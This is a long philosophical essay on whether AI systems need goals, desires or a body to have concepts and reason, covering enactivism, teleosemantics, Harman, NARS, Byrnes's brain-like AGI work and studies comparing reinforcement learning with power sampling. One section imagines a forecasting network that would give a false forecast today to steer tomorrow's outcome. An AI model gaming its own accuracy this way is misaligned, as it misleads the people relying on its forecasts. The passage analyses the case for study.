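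Dreyfus was originally criticising programs that stored facts as explicit statements. Neural networks instead learn what is relevant from examples, but in the late 1980s he and his brother Stuart Dreyfus extended the argument to them. They said a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a similarly vulnerable body. That prediction now looks doubtful, because the language models that chose the odd one out among everyday objects grouped them much as people do. However, those models learned from text written by people with bodies, so human needs may have influenced them indirectly.

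In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and his colleagues called some machines purposeful because they use feedback to correct themselves, as a homing torpedo does when it steers towards its target. Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, replied that this confuses serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, and it loses nothing by missing the ship. A machine also exists whether or not it is running, while an animal has to keep taking in matter and energy to exist, so its actions make a difference to the animal itself.

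The philosopher Alva Noë's *Rage against the machine* draws on this tradition to argue that computers don't actually do anything, not even compute. Noë sees thinking as a form of resistance and holds that creatures think and set themselves tasks because something is always disturbing them. He quotes Jonas's remark that irritability is "the germ, and as it were the atom, of having a world".

The enactivists Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo turned Jonas's idea into a theory of how meaning begins. Sugar is the same molecule whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only for an organism that can digest it. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, it treats the sugar as good for it, which enactivists call sense-making. Di Paolo added that sense-making requires an organism not only to stay alive but also to adjust its behaviour before it gets too close to the limits of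 what it can survive. His reason was that the difference between being alive and dead does not by itself make some living conditions better than others.

This gives error a meaning that does not depend on an observer. *E. coli* also swims towards some indigestible chemicals that resemble food, and by the enactivist standard that is a failure for the bacterium. In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied the theory to artificial intelligence. They required a system to produce and maintain itself, and to regulate its activity to stay within conditions it can survive. Giving a computer wheels and cameras satisfies neither condition. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low doesn't qualify either, because a flat battery leaves the robot intact.

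Survival is a rather crude standard for concepts. An astronomer who mistakes Venus for a star is wrong, even though the mistake doesn't threaten her survival. Enactivists can reply that people add social standards to biological ones, but then the correct use of "planet" depends on what astronomers do rather than on metabolism. The bacterium also meets both of Froese and Ziemke's conditions, although it probably can't use its groupings in further inference. A perishable body is therefore not sufficient for having concepts, and it would be necessary only if nothing else could supply a standard of error.

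### Whether anything matters to a computer

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, argued that nothing matters to a computer. Her essay *Robot says*, based on a 2018 lecture, compares AI systems to John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella to whom nobody has ever really mattered. Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her view that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling".

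Boden argued that robots won't want to take over society because they lack needs and desires. It doesn't follow that they lack concepts, and her essay's opening summary identifies this lack, not a lack of intelligence, as the obstacle to all-powerful AI. Harvey (2024) similarly describes present AI systems as tools with no motivations of their own, and credits them with astonishing advances.

Gaurav Suri and the psychologist Jay McClelland also accept that machines lack goals of their own, but they don't conclude that machines can't think. Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) reports that their book, *The Emergent Mind*, holds that AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". The goals that organise a system's behaviour belong largely to its designers, who choose its training data and rewards. Yet Suri believes language models think like humans in some ways,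 since a model trained only to predict the next word can translate, reason and do arithmetic. He also thinks engineers could someday give AI goal systems like those in the human brain.

Other philosophers reject the claim that nothing matters to a computer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with stored plans and memories, and concludes that they have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts of belief and desire. It doubts that a desire has to involve feeling. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also accepts attributing beliefs and desires to language models, as long as those terms don't imply anything like consciousness. It recommends much more caution about attributing consciousness.

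*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* offers an especially undemanding definition of desire. An agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about. By this definition, the game program AlphaZero desires a winning position on the chessboard. It is much less clear that winning matters to AlphaZero the way being loved matters to a person.

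If feeling makes the difference, a dilemma from the philosophy blog Conscious Entities applies. If the feeling of hunger helps to cause eating, it is part of the natural world, and a machine could in principle have it. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how it explains what hungry people do. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants are physical things, so no chain of pure logic could end in one, but that a future computer might simulate the kind of physical structure that produces them.

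The argument also depends on "matter" having the same meaning throughout. For the enactivists, sugar matters to a bacterium because it would die without food, even though it presumably feels nothing. For Boden, something matters only if someone cares about it. Her definition makes it plausible that nothing matters to a computer, but it also implies that a bacterium swimming towards useless chemicals isn't making a mistake, and enactivists think it is. Under the enactivist definition the bacterium can make mistakes, but so can a machine, provided that engineers can build one that maintains itself.

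### The frog and the pellet

Frogs have cells in their eyes that respond to small, dark, moving things. A frog will snap at a fly, but also at a pellet tossed past it. Teleosemantics, a theory associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, explains why snapping at the pellet is a mistake without assuming that the frog cares. On this theory, a system can succeed or fail even if nothing matters to it.

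The theory starts from biological functions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses the example of a heart, whose function is to pump blood. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, so biologists can say something is wrong with it. Similarly, the frog's signal exists because it led the frog's ancestors to food. When a pellet sets it off, the signal fails to do what it was selected for.

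Dretske added that learning can give a brain state a function within one lifetime, as evolution does over many. A state in an animal's brain may at first only indicate something, as smoke indicates fire. If learning then gives the state control over what the animal does because of what it indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing and can fail to perform it.

In Dretske's examples, an animal often learns through reward, and he thought that what rewards an animal depends on what it wants. This gives the dependence view some support, since wanting helps create the function. But the want isn't part of the function. Any process that puts a state in control because of what it indicates would also create the function, including one that adjusts a network's weights.

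A standard objection is that history doesn't determine exactly what a state represents. For the frog's ancestors, small, dark, moving things were usually food. Millikan says the signal represents food, because only food helped the frogs survive. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, holds that in toads, which hunt in much the same way, the signal represents small, dark, moving things. On her view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly and just had bad luck.

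The same question arises for the single unit that learned to predict a missing pixel from the majority vote of the visible ones. Noise occasionally flips most of the visible pixels, and the unit then responds to one kind of image as if it were the other. These responses are mistakes if the unit's function is to track the kind of image, but if its function is to track the visible majority, it never makes a mistake. Millikan's reasoning supports the first view, because following the visible pixels reduced the error only because those pixels depended on the kind of image. Neander's would probably support the second, and neither function requires the unit to want anything.

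### What training selects for

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply this theory to language models. A training program keeps the weight settings that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. Mutations are random, while a training program changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but they don't think this difference matters to the theory. This seems right, since a trained weight has its present value because of what earlier changes to it achieved, and the theory relies on that sort of history.

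The function is harder to identify. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the numbers inside a language model can be about things in the world, apart from how people interpret them. They build on an older puzzle about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each unfamiliar symbol leads only to other unfamiliar symbols. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position.

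Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one castaway. Intuitively, the signal for "coconut" means nothing to the octopus, because it has never come across a coconut.

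The octopus doesn't understand the messages because it has no connection to coconuts. The reason can't be that nothing matters to it, since it is alive, has wants and can die. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for having states that refer to the world.

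*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their view as two conditions. The model's internal states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. The model doesn't need direct contact with the world, because a state can carry information about coconuts through what people write about them.

The history is the more difficult condition for a model that has only learned to predict text. Suppose that 70 of every 100 texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", and the other 30 with "Canberra". If *p* is the probability that the model gives to "Sydney", its average loss is

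−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the wrong city because the wrong city is more common in the texts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes this point in general terms. Probable continuations are often appropriate ones, but at this stage the training program adjusts the model because of their probability. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it hard to see how this stage gives a model a function that involves the world.

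Engineers can change this by training a chatbot further on human ratings. If the raters know some geography, the program becomes more likely to answer "Canberra" because that answer is true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* accepts that this training selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can give a model the kind of history it needs.

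On this account, what people want from a chatbot helps determine what its states are for. If every rater believed that Australia's capital was Sydney, the same procedure would reward the false answer. One could then argue either that the model's function was to report the truth and it failed, or that its function was to please the raters and it succeeded. In both cases the preferences belong to the raters, and the model can acquire a function from them without coming to want anything itself.

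The claim that prediction alone gives no such function may also apply only to text. A video network is trained by comparing its predictions with what a camera recorded, and a cat's movements affect what the camera records. A feature that tracks the cat therefore survives training partly because of what real cats did. Representing the facts may help even a text model, because an atlas will list Canberra as Australia's capital where a careless post has Sydney, and a model that can distinguish the two sources predicts both better. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that representing the world can be a means to predicting text.

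### Functions that benefit nobody

An enactivist could object that biological functions depend on something mattering to the organism. A heart has no desires, but its pumping matters to the animal. On this view, having a function always means contributing to the life of something that can do well or badly, and a network has no such life.

Some genes cast doubt on the idea that a standard of success and failure requires something to matter to the system. In mice, a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype is passed to far more than half of a male carrier's offspring because it disables the sperm that lack it. It exists because it has this effect, and it can fail to have it, so by Millikan's standard it has a function. But it harms the mice, since males with two copies are sterile if they survive at all, and it seems odd to say that anything matters to a piece of DNA. If the example is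 sound, selection can create a standard of success and failure even when success is not good for anyone. An enactivist may answer that "function" is only a metaphor here. The two sides would then disagree about what a function is, not about networks in particular.

One weakness of teleosemantics is that it makes content depend entirely on the past. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained video network. The copy would sort cats just as well, but its states would have no history and therefore no function. *Making AI Intelligible* describes the corresponding objection about living creatures without an evolutionary past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests a partial solution, based on work by Nicholas Shea, in which a system without the right origin can acquire content by interacting with its surroundings and learning from its successes and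 failures. The copy would then start to represent cats some time after someone switched it on, even if it still sorted them in the same way.

Another reply is that the argument concerns living or conscious minds more than concepts. Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that consciousness requires biology, says in Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) that systems like the AI agents that attacked the model library Hugging Face can be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life". Someone who agrees with him can accept nearly everything that Jonas and Boden say about what machines lack, and still deny that a classification can be correct or incorrect only if it matters to the system.

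Scientists who study concepts usually don't require that anything matter to the system. In 1976, Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues trained pigeons to peck when a photograph showed a tree. They concluded that the birds had something like a concept of a tree because they also pecked correctly at photographs they had never seen. Hunger kept the pigeons pecking for grain, but it was not part of the evidence for the concept. Similarly, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* bases its claims about understanding on how a model organises and uses its features. It finds that models can unify what they have learned in ways that resemble understanding, although they differ from people in running many mechanisms side by side.

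On this approach, the standard of correct use comes from whoever is explaining the system. Suppose a researcher says that a network misclassified a fox. She describes it this way because doing so helps her predict the network's other errors and fix the network. The approach rejects the requirement that anything count as success or failure for the system itself. Haugeland would presumably answer that these are only the researcher's standards, since she is the one who cares whether the network classifies the fox correctly.

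## Whether logical reasoning needs a goal to direct it

The validity of an inference doesn't seem to depend on what anyone wants, although people can disagree about what makes it correct to call an animal a fox. An inference is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, "the carpet is wet" implies "the carpet is wet or pigs can fly".

Validity doesn't determine which conclusion a reasoner should draw next. From *p* it follows that *p* or *q*, that *p* or *r*, that *p* or *q* or *r*, and so on. A reasoner that drew valid conclusions at random could continue forever without making a mistake or learning anything useful. Something has to determine which conclusions it draws and when it stops, and that might require a goal.

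### Too many conclusions

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman built a theory of reasoning on this difference. He held that principles of reasoning are principles for revising beliefs and intentions, not principles of logic. Suppose someone believes that it rained, and that if it rained the carpet is wet. Her beliefs imply that the carpet is wet. If she touches the carpet and finds it dry, she has to give up one of her beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which.

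Harman also held that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) traces this principle to his argument against believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. According to the paper, he reasoned that a mind has limited resources and shouldn't waste them. He added that people should take on a new belief only if they are interested in whether it is true.

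A small example shows how quickly the clutter grows. Suppose a program starts with five statements:

- It rained.
- The window was open.
- Today is Tuesday.
- If it rained and the window was open, the carpet is wet.
- If the carpet is wet, the floorboards will swell.

It has two rules. It can join any two different statements with "and", and it can infer *B* from *A* together with "if *A* then *B*". In each round, it applies both rules in every possible way to the statements it already has, counting "*A* and *B*" and "*B* and *A*" as one statement.

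| Round | Total statements | Useful statement that first appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | |
| 1 | 15 | It rained and the window was open |
| 2 | 111 | The carpet is wet |
| 3 | 6,112 | The floorboards will swell |
| 4 | 18,675,223 | |

The program does reach the conclusion about the floorboards, but it also derives thousands of statements such as "it rained, and today is Tuesday and it rained".

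Now suppose a user asks the program to prove that the floorboards will swell, and it searches backwards. It looks for a statement that would yield this conclusion and finds that the carpet has to be wet. That requires rain and an open window, and the program already has both statements. The proof takes three inferences, and the program never considers what day it is.

The backward search has a goal in the strict sense, because the program represents a proof of one particular statement and selects steps to reach it. But a forward search doesn't always need one. If the programmer removes the rule for joining statements and lets the program use "it rained" and "the window was open" separately, it draws two conclusions and stops, because nothing else follows. In harder problems, a programmer can limit the length of statements or have the program try short ones first. These limits make the search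 manageable without specifying what to prove, although they can also exclude the proof someone needs.

Harman's case therefore doesn't establish that only interests can select conclusions. In *Harman's hardness arguments*, Millgram (1991) objects that in the book Harman repeatedly rejects one method of revising beliefs as too hard and concludes that its rival must be the rational one. Similarly, drawing every conclusion is impossible, but it doesn't follow that the only alternative is to draw the interesting ones.

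In 2018, the philosopher Jane Friedman argued that Harman's principle may have a more radical consequence. If a person's interests help determine whether she should form a belief at all, then no rule for revising beliefs depends on evidence alone. Even so, a person's interests could determine whether she thinks about the floorboards, while the evidence determines what she should conclude about them.

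### A desire-value for every statement

The computer scientist Pei Wang has built this distinction into a reasoning system called NARS. *The self-organization of goals*, part of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes three kinds of task. Given a judgement, NARS derives its implications. Given a question, it looks for an answer, and given a goal, it tries to make a statement true.

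Each statement *S* has a truth-value, which measures the evidence for it. An event also has a desire-value, which is the truth-value of the separate statement "*S* is desired". Suppose NARS controls a house and has the goal of keeping a room cool. It has a belief that opening the door would cool the room, which raises the desire-value of "the door is open". A goal of keeping the cat indoors would lower that desire-value. NARS adopts opening the door as a goal only if the resulting desire-value is high enough. The truth-value of "the door is open", however, depends on the evidence about the door.

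Wang extends desire-values to concepts, where they affect reasoning as well as action. NARS never has enough time or memory to process everything, so it removes low-priority tasks and, other things being equal, should favour concepts it has a strong "feeling" about. The feeling is quick to use because it summarises many past reasons for liking or disliking something. Wang concludes that any intelligent system that isn't too simple needs emotion.

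The design shows how desire could guide inference without changing what counts as evidence. It gives weaker support to Wang's claim that goals are necessary, because other quantities could set the priorities. A program might prefer concepts it has used recently, or those that have most often led to answers. Wang also uses "goal" in two senses. In his informal sense, answering a question and deriving the implications of a judgement are also goals, so it is unsurprising that all reasoning has one.

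In NARS, the first goals come from outside, and the system derives others from them using its beliefs. Because NARS doesn't keep track of which goal each one came from, a derived goal can outlast the goal that produced it or even work against it. Wang compares this to people who take up an activity for some practical purpose and later do it for fun. A derived goal could in this way become more like the system's own, even though it derives from a goal that someone supplied.

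### Learning what to think about

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, argues that a mind has to learn what to think about through reward. In *Two subsystems*, from his online series *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs start out random and improve during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly inborn circuits and sends out rewards. Jeff Hawkins divides the brain similarly but treats the neocortex as a model without goals, whereas Byrnes holds that reward also shapes what the cortex thinks.

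*Big picture of motivation*, a later part of the series, describes thoughts as a combination of constraints and choices. The constraints come from learning to predict sensory input. Someone looking at a desk with no cat on it can imagine a cat there, but she can't decide to see one. Within these constraints, she could recall a memory, plan dinner or work on a proof, and Byrnes claims that reinforcement learning determines which of these she does.

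In his account, the cortex produces a thought, and many small predictors estimate what the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste. The steering subsystem can't interpret a thought about sweets or equations directly, so it uses these estimates to give the thought a valence, an overall rating of good or bad. A thought with a high rating stays and brings up related thoughts, while one with a low rating disappears and the cortex produces another.

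*My AGI threat model*, a discussion of an earlier post by Byrnes, includes his application of this to mathematics. He thinks that even an idea like "differentiate both sides of the equation" needs a value, which a learner has to adjust to find out when the idea helps. He assumes that something like temporal-difference learning does this. In its simplest form, without discounting, the rule is

*V*(thought) ← *V*(thought) + α[*r* + *V*(next thought) − *V*(thought)],

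where *r* is the immediate reward and α the step size. Suppose a student differentiates an equation, gets a simpler one and solves it, and only the solution brings a reward of 1. All values start at zero, and α is 0.5. After the first success, the simpler equation has a value of 0.5, but differentiating still has a value of zero. After the second, differentiating has a value of 0.25, because it led to something that already had value. The student may then try differentiating before she can see how the solution will go.

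Byrnes makes a similar point about subproblems. If an inventor wants a better microscope and realises that a smaller laser would make it possible, the laser has to become valuable to her too. Otherwise she would have no reason to keep thinking about lasers.

He also argues that curiosity alone would give a young mind too little direction. It might run Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that produces intricate patterns, forever and ignore the physical world. He thinks a developing mind needs inborn rewards for attending to certain things, as newborns seem to have for faces and speech. Some of these drives may become unnecessary once the learner discovers that seeking information helps it reach its other goals.

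Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's work as a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but Byrnes presents his account of motivation as his current view, not a consensus. Some evidence fits his account. In *Learning to make better decisions*, Falk Lieder reports that a reinforcement learning model can explain how an environment's rewards affect how quickly people learn to plan further ahead. The patients with basal ganglia damage who stopped initiating thoughts also fit the account, though they could still reason when asked a question.

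One participant in the *My AGI threat model* discussion objected, citing GPT-3, that a model trained on enough varied data may learn to pick up and use new ideas within a conversation, without anyone updating a value for each idea. This makes language models a useful test of Byrnes's and Wang's claims.

### One right answer in many attempts

A language model trained only to predict text has never received a reward for a useful step. Given a maths problem, it still tends to continue with something like a solution. It hardly ever writes a valid but useless step such as "*x* is 4 or pigs can fly", because people hardly ever write that. It has learned which steps are usual from the writing of people who had reasons for taking them.

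Such a base model often reasons badly, so developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a checking program typically gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under GRPO, a common method, the model gives several answers to each problem, and the training program makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the program makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness from them.

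Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training adds reasoning ability or only makes existing ability more likely to appear. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

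Researchers average the results over a set of problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained with reward did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. For programming and picture problems, the starting models had already received some training in following instructions. On a set of problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single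 attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. For 24 of the 25 hard problems the base model had solved, at least one of its solutions was sound. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

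They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. This supports the separation view, since it suggests that a model can learn the steps of an argument by prediction alone. But finding a proof once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. If reasoning includes choosing the right steps reliably, the base model lacks part of it.

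The distinction between new and existing ability is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps. A model that chooses each step correctly half of the time will find the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will find the proof 36% of the time. One could call this the same ability with a higher success rate or, for any practical purpose, a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their measure, since even random typing would produce a correct proof if *k*, the number of attempts, were astronomically large.

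Other researchers have reported contrary results. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model with reward for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed however often it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means an ordered series of problems. A curriculum could plausibly help because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so it seldom has a success to learn from. Easier problems could first raise that rate. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually overcome the limit they found.

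### Reasoning from an untuned model

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a base model can already do, there might be another way to bring it out. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this without changing any weights. A language model normally writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, according to the probabilities it assigns. Karan and Du instead drew whole answers **x** with probability proportional to

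*p*(**x**)^α,

where *p*(**x**) is the base model's probability for the answer. They set α to 4, which makes likely answers much more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

Researchers had long used a similar method, low-temperature sampling, which raises the probability of each next token to a power without accounting for where that token leads. Suppose a model can begin a solution by factorising, which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 0.4, or by expanding, which leads to two with a probability of 0.3 each. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, so the model factorises only 16% of the time. With the same power, Karan and Du's method, power sampling, compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the model factorises 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours first steps that lead to a single very likely answer over those that lead to several less likely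 ones.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their program writes part of an answer, then rewrites everything after a random point. It decides which version to keep by comparing their probabilities, with a correction for how likely each rewrite was. After several rewrites, it extends the answer and repeats the process. On average, the method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

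They compared the methods on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

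Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in maths, the subject the model was trained on, and did better in programming. Low-temperature sampling alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary sampling. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, reinforcement learning barely helped in maths and made programming worse, so it was a weak baseline.

These results matter for the dispute over goals because the sampler receives no reward and has no access to the right answer. It compares passages only by their probability, and more probable passages happen to contain better reasoning. But Karan and Du chose α partly because it gave good scores, so their goals affected how the sampler worked.

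A later paper, *Power-SMC* (2026), reports a version of power sampling that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, describes growing evidence that reward training concentrates a model on reasoning it was already likely to produce. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), some researchers have combined power sampling with an outside reward, which helps only where there is a reliable way to check answers.

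### A few decisions

Power sampling has worked less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% on a single attempt, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and more of its answers stopped without a result or became repetitive. On MATH-500, it improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, but reinforcement learning was still about 10 points ahead.

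To find which choices made the difference, Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but whenever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, they used the reward-trained model's. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised the score to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from reward training. When they instead used the base model's own top-ranked token at such positions, after the same first word, the score was only 14.7%. The benefit therefore came mainly from which token they chose, and less from sampling with less randomness.

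The first replacement was always "Alright", the word the reward-trained model usually began with. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", and changing nothing else, recovered 35% of the gain from reward training. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait", which often precede a check, did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements.

This fits Byrnes's division between constraints and choices rather well. Prediction supplied nearly all of the text, and reward changed the choice at a few important points. The same replacements also recovered most or all of the gain on MATH-500 with three pairs of models, though all the models were small. But an early change can affect everything that follows, and on the AIME problems, the answers with replacements were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

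### The user's question and the system's desire

The strongest reasoning systems of 2026 are trained with reward, which is good evidence that reward is the most effective method developers now have for getting a model to choose useful steps reliably. A contributor to the discussion of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* suspected that a language model trained only by self-supervised learning would be less dangerous than an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but also less capable. The evidence so far supports the claim about capability.

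This doesn't mean that a reasoner must itself have learned from reward. Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Unlike their reward-trained models, the distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts. It had learned to direct its reasoning by copying, much as Lampinen's network learned to experiment by watching an expert. But the stronger model had learned from reward, so somebody's standard of success had still shaped the reasoning the smaller one copied.

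Training a system with reward does not show that it has desires, since the reward is only a training objective. When the system is in use, a user's question usually directs its reasoning. Finding the answer may then be a goal in the strict sense, but the user supplied it.

A question also differs from a desire about its subject. The homeowner asks whether the floorboards will swell because she wants them to stay flat. The program that answers her needs the question but doesn't need to prefer flat floorboards. Wang's system likewise treats questions and goals as different kinds of task. Bengio's Scientist AI relies on a similar separation between a predictor and the code around it.

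Desire may still explain why someone asks one question rather than another. A program could generate questions without any desire, for example by listing statements in order of length and trying to prove each one. Most of its theorems would be uninteresting, and a mathematician would have to decide which were worth reading.

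## Whether a system trained to predict has or acquires goals

The best examples for the separation view are predictors, such as the video network that learned to fill in hidden parts of clips. An opponent can object that prediction is itself a goal. Training adjusted the network towards accuracy over millions of steps, so accuracy looks like what it is trying to achieve.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these needn't include any representation of reward. This argument answers a similar claim about reinforcement learning, the common assumption that an agent trained with reward must want reward. A robot dog rewarded for fetching sticks might come to represent sticks, its owner, or only its next few movements, and one has to examine the trained dog to find out which.

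Likewise, a network trained with prediction error as its loss needn't represent that error, let alone want to predict accurately. But Turner's argument doesn't rule out a predictor acquiring that goal.

### A forecaster that could cheat

Suppose a café is busy on 60% of days, and a network forecasts each morning whether it will be busy that day. If the network always forecasts "busy", it is right 1.2 times in two days on average. Suppose also that a forecast of "quiet" would not affect today's customers but would keep everyone at home tomorrow. If the network forecast "quiet" on both days, it would be right with probability 0.4 today and certainly right tomorrow, an average of 1.4 correct forecasts.

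A system that understood the situation and aimed to be accurate over the two days would give the worse forecast today. Training a network on old records never rewards it for sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later, because the customers in those records had come or stayed away before the network made any forecast.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has a goal if it behaves in the right way. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires recommend. If this works reliably, Dennett held, the system really has those beliefs and desires. He gave the example of a chess program that a rival program's designer described as thinking it should get its queen out early. This description helped to predict its play, although the program contained no explicit statement of that aim.

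Dennett's notion of a goal is looser than the strict sense because it doesn't require the system to represent the outcome, but the café network still doesn't clearly qualify. On most days, we can predict its forecast just by knowing that the café is usually busy, so assuming that the network wants to be accurate adds nothing. When a false forecast would be advantageous, that assumption leads us to predict the wrong forecast.

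*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the similar example of a weather emulator, which can be a world model with no planner inside.

### Expectations that work like desires

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats desire as a kind of prediction. According to the theory, an animal keeps its observations close to what it expects, either by changing its beliefs or by acting. If an animal expects to be warm and feels cold, it can make the expectation come true by finding a sunny spot. In this theory, a preference is just a high probability that the animal assigns to an outcome.

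In a common version of the theory, an agent chooses the action *a* with the lowest value of

*G*(*a*) = −Σ *P*(*o*|*a*) log *P̃*(*o*) − (expected information gain), summed over the outcomes *o*,

where *P*(*o*|*a*) is the probability of an outcome after the action and *P̃*(*o*) is the probability that encodes the preference. Suppose *P̃* is 0.9 for a warm room and 0.1 for a cold one. Switching on a heater makes the room warm 80% of the time, and leaving it off makes the room warm 20% of the time. If the agent has nothing to learn from either action, *G* is about 0.55 for switching it on and 1.86 for leaving it off, so the agent switches it on.

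Belief and desire share one formula here, but the agent should revise them differently. If the agent learns that the heater works only half the time, it should change *P*. If the room is usually cold, the agent should not lower *P̃*(warm) to match, because it would then stop trying to heat the room. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, but if they don't match the shopper's own list, the mistake is in what he bought.

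Critics of Friston's theory objected that an animal that only avoided surprises would find a dark room and stay there. Its defenders replied that animals don't expect to sit in the dark and starve. The reply works because the animal's expectations already include its needs. An ordinary predictor has no fixed expectations of this kind, since training changes its probabilities whenever they disagree with the data. So even if every desire is a kind of prediction, it doesn't follow that a system that makes predictions has desires.

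### Goals that nobody asked for

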